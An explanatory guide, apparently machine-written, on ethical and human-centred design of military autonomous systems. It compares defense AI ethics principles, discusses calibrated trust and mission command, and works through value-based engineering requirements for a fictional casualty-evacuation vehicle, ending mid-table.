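# Ethical and human-centered design of autonomous systems that commanders can trust

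## What a commander needs from an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its own actions. Armed forces use robots to keep watch, carry supplies and attack targets. They still operate these robots mostly by remote control, but are giving them more freedom to act. The commander is the person who decides to send the machine and must answer for what it does. The operator, who handles the machine directly, may be the commander or a subordinate some distance away.

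A commander needs to know roughly the same things about an autonomous system as about a human subordinate, namely what it can do and what it will do when the plan breaks down. Engineers, ethicists and defense ministries have written many design principles meant to give commanders this knowledge. The principles rely on a few terms from military doctrine and psychology, and people use most of these terms loosely.

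### Degrees of autonomy

A driverless supply truck can have different degrees of autonomy. It has almost none if a soldier steers it by remote control. It has more if it follows points that a soldier has marked on a map and stops when something blocks the way. It has more still if the soldier gives it only a destination and it chooses the road, goes around obstacles and slows down when it needs to. Most writers accept that autonomy is a spectrum like this, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter on how soldiers and robots work together. Autonomy also varies by function, so the same truck might drive itself across a province but leave every decision about abandoning its cargo to a person.

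Definitions matter most for weapons, where there is also the least agreement on them. The US Department of Defense's policy directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions. The most widely cited test of an autonomous weapon, which Hepworth and colleagues take from the directive, is whether it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026), the US Congress's research arm, points out that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), people in the American debate routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. The US definitions may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026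 told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

A list of the decisions the machine makes alone, and the conditions in which it makes them, is more useful to a commander than the label "autonomous."

### Command, control and intent

*Command* (2024), the Australian Defence Force's doctrine for its officers, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates through rank or assignment. Responsibility and accountability come with that authority. The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines control as the regulation of forces so that they accomplish the mission as the commander intends. A colonel who orders a company to hold a bridge until dawn is exercising command. The colonel's staff exercise control when they use radio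 checks, map boundaries and hourly reports to follow the company and correct it. Neither command nor control works without the other, but a person can keep command while handing over much of the control.

Both armies hold firmly that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. The Australian version is harsher: commanders answer for what happens on their watch regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault. Its example is General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command during a 2017 raid in Yemen. An American serviceman died, an aircraft was lost, and the command estimated between four and twelve civilian casualties. Votel told a Senate committee that he was responsible for the mission. Hepworth and colleagues think the same chain of responsibility holds when a machine does the work, because people decided to deploy it. Other writers see a "responsibility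 gap" in such cases. On either view, a commander who expects to answer for a mission as Votel did has good reason to ask hard questions about the machine beforehand.

Military doctrine treats the freedom given to subordinates as a spectrum. Prescriptive command, at one end, relies on detailed orders and strict compliance. In mission command, at the other end, the commander sets the goal and the limits and leaves the execution to subordinates. The reasoning behind mission command is that events will disrupt any plan and that the person on the spot usually sees the change first.

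The US Army's example is a letter of April 4, 1864 from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman. Grant wanted all parts of the Union army to work together toward a common center. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as possible into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. Grant did not prescribe a plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's own plan early. Sherman sent one within a week, restating the purpose as he understood it.

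The core of that letter is now called commander's intent: a short statement of the mission's purpose, method and desired end state. (The Australian definition includes all three, while the American one has only purpose and end state, with a list of key tasks as an option.) Intent is useful when orders stop making sense. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Because they knew the operation's purpose, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions, roads and telephone lines they landed near. The Germans reported the paratroopers' strength as up to ten times the real figure. Doctrine writers call this disciplined initiative, in which subordinates depart from the plan to serve the intent but stay within the intent's limits.

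Both armies want the commander's intent to be no longer than a few paragraphs. A short statement works between people because the subordinate fills in the rest from training, shared experience and common sense. A machine depends on its designers to supply the rest, which is a large part of why its design matters so much to the commander.

Good armies do not naturally run on mission command, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the norm that robots now have to fit. The historian Stahel finds no "golden age" of mission command even in the Prussian and German forces that gave it its name, an argument the Australian Army Research Centre has discussed in its journal. Individual commanders also move between delegation and central control. When Lieutenant General John Monash planned the 1918 attack on the French village of Hamel, he wanted tanks to lead, but he gave way to his subordinates, who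 preferred infantry behind a rolling artillery barrage. Once the fighting began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders, and his corps took the position in 93 minutes.

The Australian Defence Force prefers mission command but recommends tight direction for offensive cyber operations and for standoffs where a miscalculation could be disastrous. Its principles of mission command, unlike the US Army's, include verification. Commanders check inexperienced teams and complex missions more than experienced teams on simple missions. By that standard, they should check a newly fielded robot as closely as they would an inexperienced team.

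### Trust that fits the machine

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness belongs to the system: it is the set of properties that make relying on it justified. The two come apart easily. A vehicle with a pleasant voice and a poor obstacle detector may win a platoon's trust without deserving it. (Whether anyone can properly trust a machine at all is a separate dispute.)

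In their influential review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An operator may trust an automatic controller but work by hand because there is no time to engage it, and a commander may send a robot he doubts because he has no helicopter to send instead. How often a unit uses its robots is therefore weak evidence of how much it trusts them.

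Lee and See divide the reasons for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. For an autonomous supply truck, performance is its record on similar runs. Process is how it picks a route and whether that method suits the terrain. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. People who know only the truck's record tend to have fragile trust, because one bad run takes away their only reason to trust it.

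People can trust a system too much or too little. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-trust means relying on a system less than its performance justifies. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. In the military, soldiers who will not use a capable machine have to do its work themselves. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the situation at hand.

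Trust has to fit the situation at hand, so a single level of trust for the whole machine is too coarse. A driver who trusts the truck on a dry road should trust it less in smoke, and should be able to trust its steering without trusting its assessment of whether a bridge will hold. Lee and See call this specificity, and they say designers and trainers should aim for both specificity and calibration. Their evidence came from autopilots and process plants, but the framework is still applied to AI agents that advise people under time pressure, for instance in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*.

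Designers should aim for trust that matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. When trust and capability differ, a designer can change the system or change what people believe about it. Raising trust helps only if it was too low. A more reassuring display on a system that people already trust too much makes accidents such as ship groundings more likely, and the commander is responsible for them.

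Making commanders suspicious of automation in general is no better. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the rest detected 18.7%. One odd result should not carry much weight, but Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, which is what a commander needs to do.

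### The requirement

In an April 2026 chapter, Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass, of two Australian universities and RAND Australia, argue for "meaningful human command", in which people would govern military machines by setting intent and limits instead of supervising each action. They close with three requirements. First, robots need more autonomy, because a machine with a few fixed actions cannot interpret an intent. Second, robots and commanders need to communicate constantly. Third, designers need to apply ethically aligned and responsible principles so that humans can trust the robots, and human-centric principles so that the robots are easy to use and ready to operate under a human commander.

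Hepworth and colleagues state that last requirement in two sentences and do not say how to meet it, which is understandable in a chapter about something else. They want the principles to "ensure" that humans can trust the robots, which a careless engineer could try to achieve with an interface that merely reassures people. Elsewhere in the chapter they name calibrated trust as a key outcome of the field, so they probably mean that good design should give people sound reasons to trust the robots and let them see when those reasons no longer hold.

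They make these abstract demands concrete with a fictional uncrewed ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery while the battle goes on and enemy air defenses keep helicopters away. Because the example is invented, it proves nothing about real machines.

The two sentences mix three kinds of principle. Ethical principles concern what the system should respect, starting from stated human values. This is usually called "ethically aligned design", which is also the title of guidance from the engineering association IEEE. For the casualty vehicle, an ethical question is how much extra danger to the wounded soldier is acceptable to keep enemy fire away from the rest of the unit. Responsible principles concern who is accountable for the system and how an organization governs it. They cover who certified the vehicle for this task, who may send it, and who investigates if the soldier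 dies on the way. Human-centered principles concern how the system fits its users, such as whether a medic under fire can load the stretcher and read the screen, and whether a commander who has not slept can give the vehicle a mission without making a mistake.

The three kinds overlap in practice. Many governments have "responsible AI" policies, which Hepworth and colleagues summarize as calling for systems that are ethical, equitable, traceable, explainable and governable. That list mixes at least two of the three kinds. Distinguishing them is still useful because a system can pass on one and fail on another. For example, a vehicle may have good priorities and a complete chain of signatures but still be no help because the medic cannot work the latch.

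### What war changes

Much of what designers know about people and robots comes from civilian life, and some of it applies to military use. Searching a field for weeds or a disaster site for survivors is similar enough to military surveillance for the lessons to carry over. Lessons from using a surgical robot in a city hospital are harder to apply in a field hospital, where bandwidth is limited, signals are delayed and the surgical team is under severe stress. Hepworth and colleagues attribute the difference to three features of military use.

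Armies exist to use force, so a military robot that extends that force needs a higher standard of assurance and clearer accountability than a warehouse robot does. Like a civilian robot, it has to withstand weather and wear, but it also faces enemies who study it, jam its links and try to deceive it. A good test record is therefore worth less, because the enemy will look for cases the testers missed. Jamming also makes it risky to depend on an unbroken connection to a human supervisor. Each side tries to sense, decide and act before the other, which is a main reason for wanting autonomy, and every pause for a human check gives up some of the speed advantage. Advocates of control and advocates of command disagree mainly about how much of that loss to accept.

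The three features do not apply equally to every machine. The casualty vehicle is unarmed and not designed to harm anyone, but an enemy may target it and its passenger needs treatment quickly. A designer has to ask which of the three features apply to the task, rather than apply the whole debate about weapons to every vehicle that carries casualties.

Meeting the requirement takes a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. A defense organization first chooses its principles. Engineers, lawyers and officers turn each principle into a testable requirement. They set limits on what the system may decide alone, then design an interface that makes those limits clear to users. They decide what information the system shows, explains and records. Testers check the system against the requirements, and an authority approves it or sends it back. When units begin to use the system, trainers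 compare the commander's trust with the system's actual performance and correct trust that is too high or too low. Auditors then check whether the system and the people around it followed the principles.

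## Choose the principles the system must meet

Defense ministries, NATO and an engineering association have all published ethical principles for AI, and a project usually inherits a set from the organization that funds it. The sets look very similar, but they differ in how binding they are, in a few demands that only some of them contain, and in how people interpret the terms they share. A project therefore has to decide what to add to the set it inherits and which demand takes priority when two conflict.

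### Who wrote the principles and whom they bind

None of the main sets of ethical principles is law. At most, a set has the force of an order inside one organization. The law of armed conflict applies whether or not a ministry adopts such principles, and NATO and the UK both state that their principles do not change existing legal obligations.

The American set comes closest to that. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months on a proposal, and the secretary of defense adopted five principles by memorandum in February 2020. The US Department of Defense's announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, covers both combat and non-combat uses. "Responsible" means personnel exercise judgment and care and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. "Equitable" means the department deliberately works to minimize unintended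 bias. "Traceable" means the relevant people understand the technology and can audit its data sources and design. "Reliable" means each system has explicit, well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its life. "Governable" means people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

According to ANSI (2019), the American standards institute, the Board had recommended that human beings remain responsible for the development, use and "outcomes" of AI systems, and that the department "avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people. The department dropped "outcomes" and softened "avoid" to "minimize", although it also strengthened the Board's "should" to "will". Commanders already answer for outcomes under Army doctrine, so the omission changes little for them, but an engineer who reads only the five principles will not find that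 duty there.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is also internal policy. Officials consulted over 100 experts for more than 18 months before settling on five principles. The least familiar is human-centricity, which goes well beyond human-centered design by requiring teams to weigh a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action. The others are responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Commanders get some leverage from a clause under which whoever is formally responsible for a system should refuse that responsibility unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks.

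The UK Ministry of Defence has since added a policy on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1*, which rests on meaningful human control. This requires people to keep enough understanding of a system, and enough power to intervene, to be responsible for its use of force. A 2025 report by the ministry describes senior officers who must make sure that their organizations can show how they addressed each principle.

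NATO adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The allies commit to these as a baseline, and several already had national principles of their own. The published text contains no penalty for an ally that ignores them. In October 2022, NATO set up a review board to help put the principles into practice. NATO later restated them in its revised AI strategy, and its plan for autonomy confirms that they apply to autonomous systems that use AI, according to a summary NATO published.

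The Australian set is not binding. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2019 workshop in Canberra that drew 104 people from 45 organizations, and it states that the result is not an official position. Participants posted 84 hypotheses about ethical AI on an online platform, attached evidence for and against them, and voted. Only 56 of the 104 took part in this, and the report describes the data as patchy. Because participants thought that existing principles could contradict one another, the report frames its five "facets" as questions: who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions.

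### *Ethically Aligned Design* and its missing chapter

IEEE has no authority over any armed force, but defense writers have borrowed from it. Volunteers began work on IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2015 and released a first draft in December 2016. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the committee on general principles, presented the draft in a Robohub article, also titled *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), as a request for input like the open documents engineers used to define the internet. Engineers, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists and diplomats took part. The first edition followed in 2019. It had hundreds of contributors and carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of their institutions.

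Its eight general principles are demanding but voluntary. Designers who follow them must respect human rights, treat human well-being as a main measure of success, and give people control over their own data. They must also produce evidence that the system works and suits its purpose, guard against misuse, and specify the skills that operators need. The principles on transparency and accountability allow no exceptions. The basis of any decision should "always be discoverable", and the system must supply an unambiguous rationale for every decision. That requirement would be hard to meet with a neural network that recognizes vehicles in camera images. The UK Ministry of Defence is more lenient. It accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully, and asks that people be able to audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy whoever is accountable.

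IEEE had a committee, "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems", to draft a chapter on weapons. Its chair, Peter Asaro, had argued for a ban on such weapons in 2012. The first edition omitted the chapter for what IEEE called "timing reasons", so it could still be published later. Chapters on extended reality and the safety of very advanced AI were omitted for the same reason, so IEEE does not appear to have singled out weapons. Without the chapter, military readers have little guidance. The general principles apply to all types of autonomous system, list the Geneva Conventions among the texts to respect, and keep machines subordinate to human judgment, but they contain nothing specific about choosing a target or using force.

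### Where the sets agree

The table matches the principles by what they require, since their names can be misleading. A dash means the set has no principle on that point, even if the accompanying text mentions it.

| | IEEE | US Department of Defense | NATO | UK Ministry of Defence | Devitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary guidance | Department policy | Commitment by allies | Ministry policy | None (workshop report) |
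| People answer for the system | Accountability | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| People can understand or trace what it does | Transparency | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Traceability |
| Evidence shows that it works | Effectiveness | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Governance; trust |
| People can stop it when it misbehaves | – | Governable | Governability | Partly, under responsibility | Governance (how people control it) |
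| Designers reduce unintended bias | – | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | – |
| Its use is lawful | Human rights | – | Lawfulness | – (law is the stated foundation) | Law |
| Designers weigh its effects on people | Human rights; well-being | – | – | Human-centricity | – |
| Operators have the right skills | Competence | Partly, under traceable | – | Partly, under understanding | Partly, under responsibility |
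| Only in this set | Control over personal data | – | – | – | Surrender and protected symbols; de-escalation; supply chain |

All five sets require responsibility, understanding and evidence, but the groups copied from one another. NATO drew on its members' approaches, and its reliability principle repeats the American one almost word for word. The Canberra organizers loaded their platform with hypotheses adapted from IEEE before the workshop began. The agreement is useful to a program that works with allies, but it is weak evidence that the list is complete.

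The gaps in these principles deserve more attention. The UK principles require defined means of human control but, unlike the American and NATO principles, do not explicitly require the ability to switch a system off. The five American principles do not require anyone to consider how a system affects the people around it, apart from bias. Only the Australian workshop raised the question of whether a machine can recognize surrender or a red cross, which is surprising given how much concern there is in this field about the laws of war.

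Scholars have tried to write more complete lists for defense. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, in *Taming the Killer Robot*, propose eleven principles as an alternative to a ban on autonomous weapons. They say military AI should be:

- socially accepted and politically legitimate
- compliant with national law
- interoperable with allies' systems
- justified and explainable
- under a system of human control and accountability
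- certified as safe and secure
- ethical by design
- free of unjust bias
- compatible with the flourishing of military personnel
- sensitive to the environment
- ready for malfunction

The last principle is the most useful addition. Galliott and colleagues think that designing a weapon to fail safely is arguably more important than trying to make it failure-proof, citing a 2007 friendly-fire accident with an Oerlikon gun. They also favor a "minimally just" weapon, which could cancel a human-ordered attack if it detected surrendering troops or a protected symbol. Many commanders would welcome that, but some would not, because the machine would be overruling them. Galliott and colleagues' eleven principles include no rule for whose judgment prevails when the machine has misread the symbol.

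*Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* (Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues, 2021) offers a shorter list: justified and overridable uses, just and transparent systems and processes, human moral responsibility, meaningful human control, and reliable AI systems. Its first principle includes the power to override, while the official UK list published a year later only calls for control in general terms. Taddeo sat on the panel that advised the British ministry on its principles, so the two lists are not independent despite this difference.

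### How "responsible" changed its meaning

Copying the right words into a requirements document does not define them. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, describes "Responsible AI" as the Pentagon's approach to putting its five principles into practice. In 2022 the department expected that approach to build trust and so speed up adoption.

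On January 9, 2026, the secretary of war (formerly the secretary of defense) gave the term "responsible AI" a different emphasis. The US Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) "clarifies" the term by ruling out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. The secretary also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to include the phrase "any lawful use" in contracts for AI services within 180 days. These instructions do not repeal the five principles, but a supplier who promises "responsible AI" may now mean the terms of a license rather than the quality of the engineering.

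The department's main reason is speed. It sees military AI as a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and it does not want troops using models that are months or years old. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also argued that the department historically deployed too little AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) adds that no company or adversary should be able to disable, degrade or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. A commander cannot trust a casualty vehicle if its supplier can switch off the software halfway to the surgeon, however good the supplier's motives. There is also a democratic argument that elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide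 which lawful missions an army carries out.

These are good arguments against a supplier's veto, but they do not show that a model suits the mission. Developers sometimes restrict a use because they know their model performs badly at it. If the department removes the restriction, its own testers have to find the weakness. The strategy gives them less time to do so, because it calls for new models to reach the force within 30 days of public release and lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. A new board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The five principles rest on a memorandum, so it seems the board could waive requirements that engineers derive from them. "Lawful" is also a lower standard than the one NATO and the UK set for themselves when they adopted ethical principles in addition to the law.

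The White House's June memorandum partly answers this objection. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, calls for rigorous testing, and keeps commanders accountable for meeting its civil-liberties obligations. The remaining disagreement is about facts. The January strategy treats checks largely as a source of delay, while GAO holds that responsible development lets troops adopt AI quickly and confidently, and the UK Ministry of Defence likewise denies that safety impedes innovation. A program can gather its own evidence by recording how long each review takes and what faults it finds.

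### Vague principles and a worked conflict

Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, take seriously an older complaint that ethical principles are too vague to guide anyone. They cite one critic who calls AI principles "meaningless" and "toothless", and a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues of software engineering students and professional developers. In that study, survey answers did not differ significantly between people who had read a code of ethics and people who had not. This suggests that just sending the five principles to a contractor may not change much, but the study doesn't show what happens when a principle becomes a contract requirement with a test attached.

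Conflict between principles is harder to deal with than vagueness, because more precise wording can make the conflict worse. Explainability, for example, can conflict with speed. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a ship that must defend itself against hypersonic weapons and may have to fire faster than a person could react. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 1.7 kilometers a second. If the ship detects it 30 kilometers away, the ship has less than 18 seconds to identify it and shoot it down.

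If the designers require an officer to read the system's reasons before it fires, an incoming missile may reach the ship while the officer is reading. Using the fastest classifier they can find and keeping no record of its reasoning gives the ship its best chance of surviving. But if the system then shoots down a friendly aircraft, the commander has to answer for it even though nobody can establish why it happened.

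A better design provides the explanation before and after the engagement. The commander approves in advance the sector, speeds and altitudes in which the system may fire, and the system stores its sensor data and the rule it applied. The British ministry accepts this kind of control, through a system's operating parameters, as a possible form of human involvement. The drawback is that nobody can stop a mistaken shot in time, which is acceptable for some targets but not for others. A slower missile, at 250 meters a second, needs two minutes to cover the same 30 kilometers, which is long enough for an officer to check. The check is also more valuable at that speed because airliners fly about as fast. The designers might therefore require approval before the system fires on slow targets and waive it for fast ones, but they could not work out the dividing speed from either principle.

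Galliott and colleagues would settle such conflicts by appealing to broader doctrine, such as just war theory and the law of armed conflict. This helps in extreme cases, because the law prohibits indiscriminate fire, but it does not determine which speed to choose. They propose oversight by independent experts to answer the criticism that nobody enforces principles, citing the public backlash when Google's AI ethics board collapsed after little more than a week. That shows that a board can embarrass a company, but it is a poor precedent for supervising a navy.

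Blanchard and colleagues accept that principles cannot settle these conflicts. They compare them to the principles of a constitution, which someone has to balance in each case, and they ask organizations to make the balancing explicit. They find hidden choices in five places:

- **The model of the system's life.** Too few stages leave blind spots, and too many make the guidance unusable.
- **Who takes part.** Wider consultation brings in more interests but is harder to manage and runs into secrecy.
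- **The goal of accountability.** Checks before deployment promote compliance, while reports afterwards promote openness and public trust.
- **The audit.** Insiders know the system better and outsiders are more impartial. Numerical measures are useful but can hide a clash between principles.
- **Transparency.** Openness competes with the protection of sensitive information and with military necessity.

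When an organization cannot reveal the details, they suggest that it disclose the criteria it used to strike the balance. The navy in the example could say publicly that it requires human approval whenever there is time for it, but keep the speed threshold secret from the enemy.

On this view, principles are bad instructions but still worth having as a list of things that somebody must decide. That seems right, although it depends on who decides. Blanchard and colleagues complain that existing American guidance leaves hard ethical judgments to local practitioners who may lack the expertise, and that the Australian method does not show how to get from its facets to ethical requirements. A written trade-off may still be a bad one, but a commander can see it before the mission and object to it.

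### Making the choice

A program should start with the principles that bind it and treat the law as a baseline. If allies will use the system or lend it to one another, NATO's six principles are a sensible minimum, because partners will want assurances about a machine they did not design. The team should then look for gaps. A British project would do well to add an explicit requirement that the system can be deactivated, and an American project would do well to add a duty to weigh the system's effects on the people it affects.

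Which other principles are worth adding depends on the task. For the casualty vehicle, IEEE's principle on personal data is relevant because the vehicle may transmit medical information. The Australian question about protected symbols matters if the vehicle displays a red cross. Environmental sensitivity probably matters less on that journey. Each extra principle costs money to test and may conflict with the others, so the list should exclude any that would not change the design.

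The team also needs to record its definition of each term, along with the date and the source document. "Responsible AI" may commit a supplier to different things in an American contract from 2021 than in one from late 2026.

Finally, the team should identify which principles are likely to conflict during the mission and name the person who will decide each conflict. For the casualty vehicle, the wounded soldier's safety may conflict with the unit's. The commander who will answer for the result should approve the priority before the vehicle leaves and know which principle it puts second. An engineer should not make that decision alone through a default setting.

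## Turn each principle into a requirement that can be tested

To test whether a vehicle "respects human life", a team needs a specific requirement, such as that the vehicle reports a falling pulse to a medic within 30 seconds. Deriving that requirement from the principle takes a series of decisions, many about ethics or medicine rather than software. A team that skips them is likely to measure whatever is easiest.

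The main standard for this step is IEEE 7000, which a volunteer working group wrote between 2016 and 2021. According to the magazine Technology and Society, the group replied to over a thousand comments before IEEE approved the seventh draft. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, then adopted the text as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). The standard is voluntary and covers products of every kind, including defense systems, though *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) reports that the vote on including them was very close. Its users call the approach value-based engineering.

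### From a value to a requirement

The team begins with a concept of operations, a plain-language description of what the system will do, where, and with whom. It covers outside suppliers, because a careless supplier can violate a value that the team's own engineers respected. It also covers the setting, which affects who has a stake in the system. Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine a crewless version of the Gepard, a retired German anti-aircraft tank. It would mainly concern auditors, procurement officials and researchers if it were a technology demonstrator, but soldiers on both sides and any civilians nearby if it were used in combat.

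Next, the team lists everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. For the casualty vehicle, the list would include the medic, the commander, the surgeons and the villagers along the route. The wounded soldier is unconscious and cannot be interviewed. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) provides for an advocate in such cases, and a soldier who has survived a similar journey would be a good choice.

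The team then asks these people, or their representatives, three questions from three schools of moral philosophy. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, give them in roughly this form (Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group):

- What good and bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale?
- What would it do to the character of the people it affects in the long run?
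- Which of the values at stake matter so much that society should preserve them?

*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020) tried the questions on a telemedicine start-up that planned to refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. The question about effects produced the most ideas, and the question about character produced the most original ones, including the worry that rating one another would make doctors competitive and dishonest. For the casualty vehicle, the question about character might raise the worry that units will become less willing to fetch their own wounded.

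Asking people about their values can still be useful after a project has chosen its principles because, according to Spiekermann and Winkler, a ready-made list narrows what people notice. They describe two groups of students who analyzed a system for tracking customers inside a fashion store. One group had read a list of values that included privacy, and it named privacy as the main issue. The other group had no list but went to the store and talked to elderly customers, who cared more about getting help quickly. Because only the second group visited the store, the visit may explain the different results better than the list does. Still, holding the interviews first and comparing the answers with the official principles afterwards takes little extra work.

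The start-up's business plan had mentioned 12 values, but the people consulted named 467 possible effects, 253 good and 214 bad. A "value lead", someone trained in both ethics and engineering, groups such answers around a few core values and draws on law and philosophy to fill the gaps. For the start-up, this took several days and produced 14 groups.

Leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Among other things, they must agree that the system is good for society and does not use people merely as a means, and they must take existing ethical guidelines into account. The responsible executives sign the ranking. Spiekermann and Winkler see a missing signature as a good reason to reconsider a decision. They also believe that some values are naturally higher than others, such as respect between doctors over efficiency. This ordering is little help with the casualty vehicle,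 where the patient's life must be weighed against the lives of the unit.

For each core value, the team identifies "value qualities", the ways the value appears in practice, and turns each one into an ethical value requirement. The requirement may apply to the machine or to the organization. The start-up's chief executive ranked equal access to good doctors first. Software could hide a patient's insurance status on the doctor's screen, but the company itself would also have to find specialists willing to treat poor patients.

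Finally, the team asks what could stop the system from meeting each requirement and writes system requirements to counter those threats. If lives are at stake, the team also works out how much harm each threat could do, chooses safeguards to match, and records the remaining risk. A numbered "value register" links every system requirement back to a value, so an engineer who later wants to remove a sensor to save weight can look up why it was included.

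### A worked requirement for the casualty vehicle

Suppose the team has put the patient's life first. Part of its register might look like this, with all numbers here and below purely illustrative:

| Number | Type of entry | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Core value | The patient's life |
| 1.1 | Value quality | Someone notices when the patient gets worse |
| 1.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | A warning of deterioration reaches the medic within 30 seconds in 95 percent of trials |
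| 1.1.1a | System requirement | Sensors measure pulse, breathing and blood oxygen every 5 seconds |
| 1.1.1b | System requirement | If the main radio link fails, the vehicle switches to a second link within 10 seconds |
| 1.1.1c | Organizational requirement | A named medic carries the receiver and hands it to a named replacement |

Most of the terms in entry 1.1.1 still need definitions. A doctor has to decide which readings count as deterioration. "Reaches the medic" could mean that the receiver buzzes or that the medic acknowledges the warning. "Trials" could mean runs on a quiet test range or runs with radio jamming. Suppose the vehicle delivers 95 percent of warnings on time over a clear link but only 50 percent under jamming, and the enemy jams 40 percent of journeys. Then it delivers 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77 percent on time in the field, even though it passed its test on the quiet range.

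A vehicle that sounded an alarm every 30 seconds, regardless of the patient's condition, would also meet the requirement every time. The team therefore needs a second requirement that strictly limits false alarms. If 10 patients in 100 deteriorate on the way and the vehicle gives a correct warning for nearly all of them, but also gives a false alarm on 30 of the other 90 journeys, only about a quarter of its alarms are real. A medic with other patients to treat would soon start ignoring the alarms.

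The 5 percent of failures that the requirement allows may not be spread evenly among patients. Clip-on oxygen sensors work badly when little blood reaches the fingers, which is common after heavy bleeding. The vehicle could therefore pass overall while failing many of the patients who most need the alarm. A separate threshold for patients in shock would expose this.

Even a better version would leave out most of what keeps the patient alive, including the choice of route, the roughness of the ride, and what the medic can do about a warning if nobody is traveling with the patient. The requirement could also endanger the patient, because each radio warning may help the enemy locate the vehicle. Specifying the software is not enough either. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot still affects the space around it after someone turns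 it off. A rule that the vehicle must stop when it detects a fault could leave the patient stranded in the open.

### Lighter methods

IEEE 7000 takes a lot of work. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, told Spiekermann that it would change 80 to 85 percent of how one designs a system, but that he would use it again. The standard also requires suppliers to open their systems to inspection, which many will not do.

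The standard draws heavily on value sensitive design, which researchers have developed since the 1990s and applied in over 200 case studies. This method combines three kinds of investigation. The conceptual part identifies the people affected and their values, the empirical part studies how people respond to the technology, and the technical part examines how the design supports or obstructs those values. A team can start with any of the three and repeat them as the design changes.

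Spiekermann and Winkler complain that value sensitive design has no fixed procedure that a company can follow and trace, and that it leaves the choice of ethical theory open, so many teams consider only benefits and harms. They are promoting a competing method, but the first complaint is serious for a defense contractor, who may have to show an auditor where each requirement came from. The freedom is an advantage for a laboratory that does not yet know what its robot will be used for.

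The Australian method, whose five questions came out of the Canberra workshop, gives developers three tools. A checklist prompts them to describe the military context, the decisions the AI will support and how it will work with its operators. A risk matrix lists each ethical risk with an action, a responsible person and a date. For riskier programs, the contractor also writes a legal and ethical assurance plan. These tools are good for making sure somebody deals with a known risk, but less good for discovering values nobody has thought of. A team can also fill in the matrix without specifying a threshold.

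The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, is a voluntary set of online assessments and resources for applying the five American principles to a project, from planning to use. A contract that relies on it should specify the version.

| Method | What it produces | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
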